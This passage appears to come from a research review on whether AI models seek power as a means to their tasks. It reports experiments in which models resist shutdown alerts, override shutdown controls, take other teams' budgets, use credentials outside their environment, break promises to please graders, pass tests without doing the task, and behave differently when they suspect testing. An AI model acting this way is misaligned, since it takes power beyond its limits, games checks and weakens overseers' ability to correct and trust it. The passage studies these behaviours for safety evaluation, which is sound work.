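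These scores exclude resistance to changing goals, which Azarm and colleagues recorded separately. Partway through a run, the model received a security alert with an instruction to abandon its task. Opus 4.6 refused in 60% to 70% of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 40%, mostly because they doubted that the alert was genuine. Counting these refusals as shutdown avoidance would make Opus 4.6 an example of a model that often resists being stopped but hardly ever seeks resources.

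### Whether usefulness drives the behaviour

To support the instrumental reading, an experiment should vary whether the power would help. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models and seven computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's budget or overriding a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The rate depended heavily on the condition, with 210 runs in each.

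| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful, official route blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows resemble the test with the delivery robot's master key. The models rarely took budgets or extra access that wouldn't help, which is evidence against both the idea that they were following a fixed routine and the idea that having these things was a final goal. Calling the task critical made no difference, and adding a threat to the model's existence made almost none.

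Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. One involved taking another team's budget, and the other two overriding maintenance or shutdown controls. So shutdown avoidance and resource acquisition appeared in the same experiment, apparently because both helped with the task. In most cases the model tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. Their tasks were also short, so models had little reason to build up power for later.

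In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute found weaker signs that models choose actions for their consequences. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios and varied 12 features independently. Six of these, such as whether someone will review the model's actions, should matter to an agent working out what would serve its goals. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant material in the scenario. The two groups explained the models' unsanctioned behaviour about equally well.

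One of the six strategic features, whether the unsanctioned action would work, had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the behaviour. They also say that their cues about success were fairly subtle and that they don't know whether the models noticed them. That might explain why usefulness mattered more in *Instrumental Choices*.

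Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about a source of bias in such experiments. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario with a shutdown threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher tuned every other detail with the threat in place. To reduce this bias, they adjusted their scenarios using random combinations of the 12 features. Anthropic's blackmail scenario is more exposed to it.

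### Reward as a rival explanation

A model might also take extra access because it expects whoever grades its work to reward a finished task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader wants. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the developer preferred another; in the other set, these preferences were reversed. If the copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or the developer's.

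The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. In another test, a model had to promise not to use a certain tool but could finish the task only by using it. The late version's choice to keep or break the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's choice did.

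Højmark and colleagues show that reward-seeking can exist and grow during training. They didn't run tests involving shutdown or resources, so their work doesn't show that reward-seeking explains the other results. Their definition of reward-seeking also includes models that please the grader to avoid modification or gain influence later. In those cases, reward-seeking would itself be a means to power.

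SysAdmin offers some indirect support for the reward explanation. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 scored 8.9% and 8.4% for passing tests without properly doing the task, well above their scores for self-preservation or acquiring resources. Pressure to succeed seems to have led them to cheat more than to seek power.

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark built by He and colleagues in 2025, tests whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues place it among tests that often cover only one family of behaviours or put models under unusual pressure. Earlier questionnaires by Perez and colleagues, summarised in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), suggested that models state a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback.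 But a model's questionnaire answers may differ from what it does with tools. A better test of He and colleagues' question would compare successive versions from one training run, as Højmark and colleagues did, but on tasks where staying on or gaining resources only sometimes helps.

### Differences between models

Similar models can differ greatly in how often they reach beyond their limits, which we might not expect if most goals led capable agents to seek power whatever their training. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had tested two Claude models in an environment with deliberately weakened barriers. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, while the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. This is strong evidence that capability alone doesn't determine the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic removed an underlying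 motive, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and may have behaved differently for that reason.

These figures support only the behavioural reading of "power as a goal". Credentials are a kind of power, but a model may use them just to finish its task. To learn more, we would have to compare scenarios where the credentials help with the task to scenarios where they don't.

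The same model can also behave very differently in different experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64% of Zhang and colleagues' episodes and took shortcuts in 16.7% of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' runs, but it ignored at most 1.1% of Biyani and colleagues' stop requests when it could check who had sent them. Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs, although it refused most of the security alerts in SysAdmin. A single score for "shutdown avoidance" would therefore predict either model's behaviour poorly.

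Not all failures involve power. A model can act against the wishes of the people it works for without gaining anything that would help it with other goals. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes separate tests for whether a model seeks power as an end and whether it seeks power as a means. In the first, the model answers multiple-choice questions about situations with no obvious task to complete. In the second, it acts as an agent with a task, and the tester watches for power-seeking as a step towards completing it. Separating the two is useful, but a model may choose the option that gives it power on a questionnaire because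 that option fits the story in the question. A stronger version would give the model tools in both tests and change one fact at a time.

| What the tester changes | If the model serves its task | If it tries to please the grader | If it values power for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task ends, and so does the grading | Gives up extra access | Gives up extra access | Keeps it |
| The task continues, but the grader rewards giving up access | Keeps access it needs | Gives it up | Keeps it |
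| An equally good successor takes over the task and its grading | Hands over access | Hands over access | Keeps it |

Testers could check for role-play by presenting the same facts as a dramatic story and as a dull maintenance notice. A model acting out a story should change its behaviour more between the two versions than one responding to what it would gain or lose.

None of the experiments above combines all these changes, and combining them would take many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 runs in each condition. The tasks would also have to be longer. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 turns per task and suggest tests that last days or weeks, because a model has little reason to gather power it won't have time to use.
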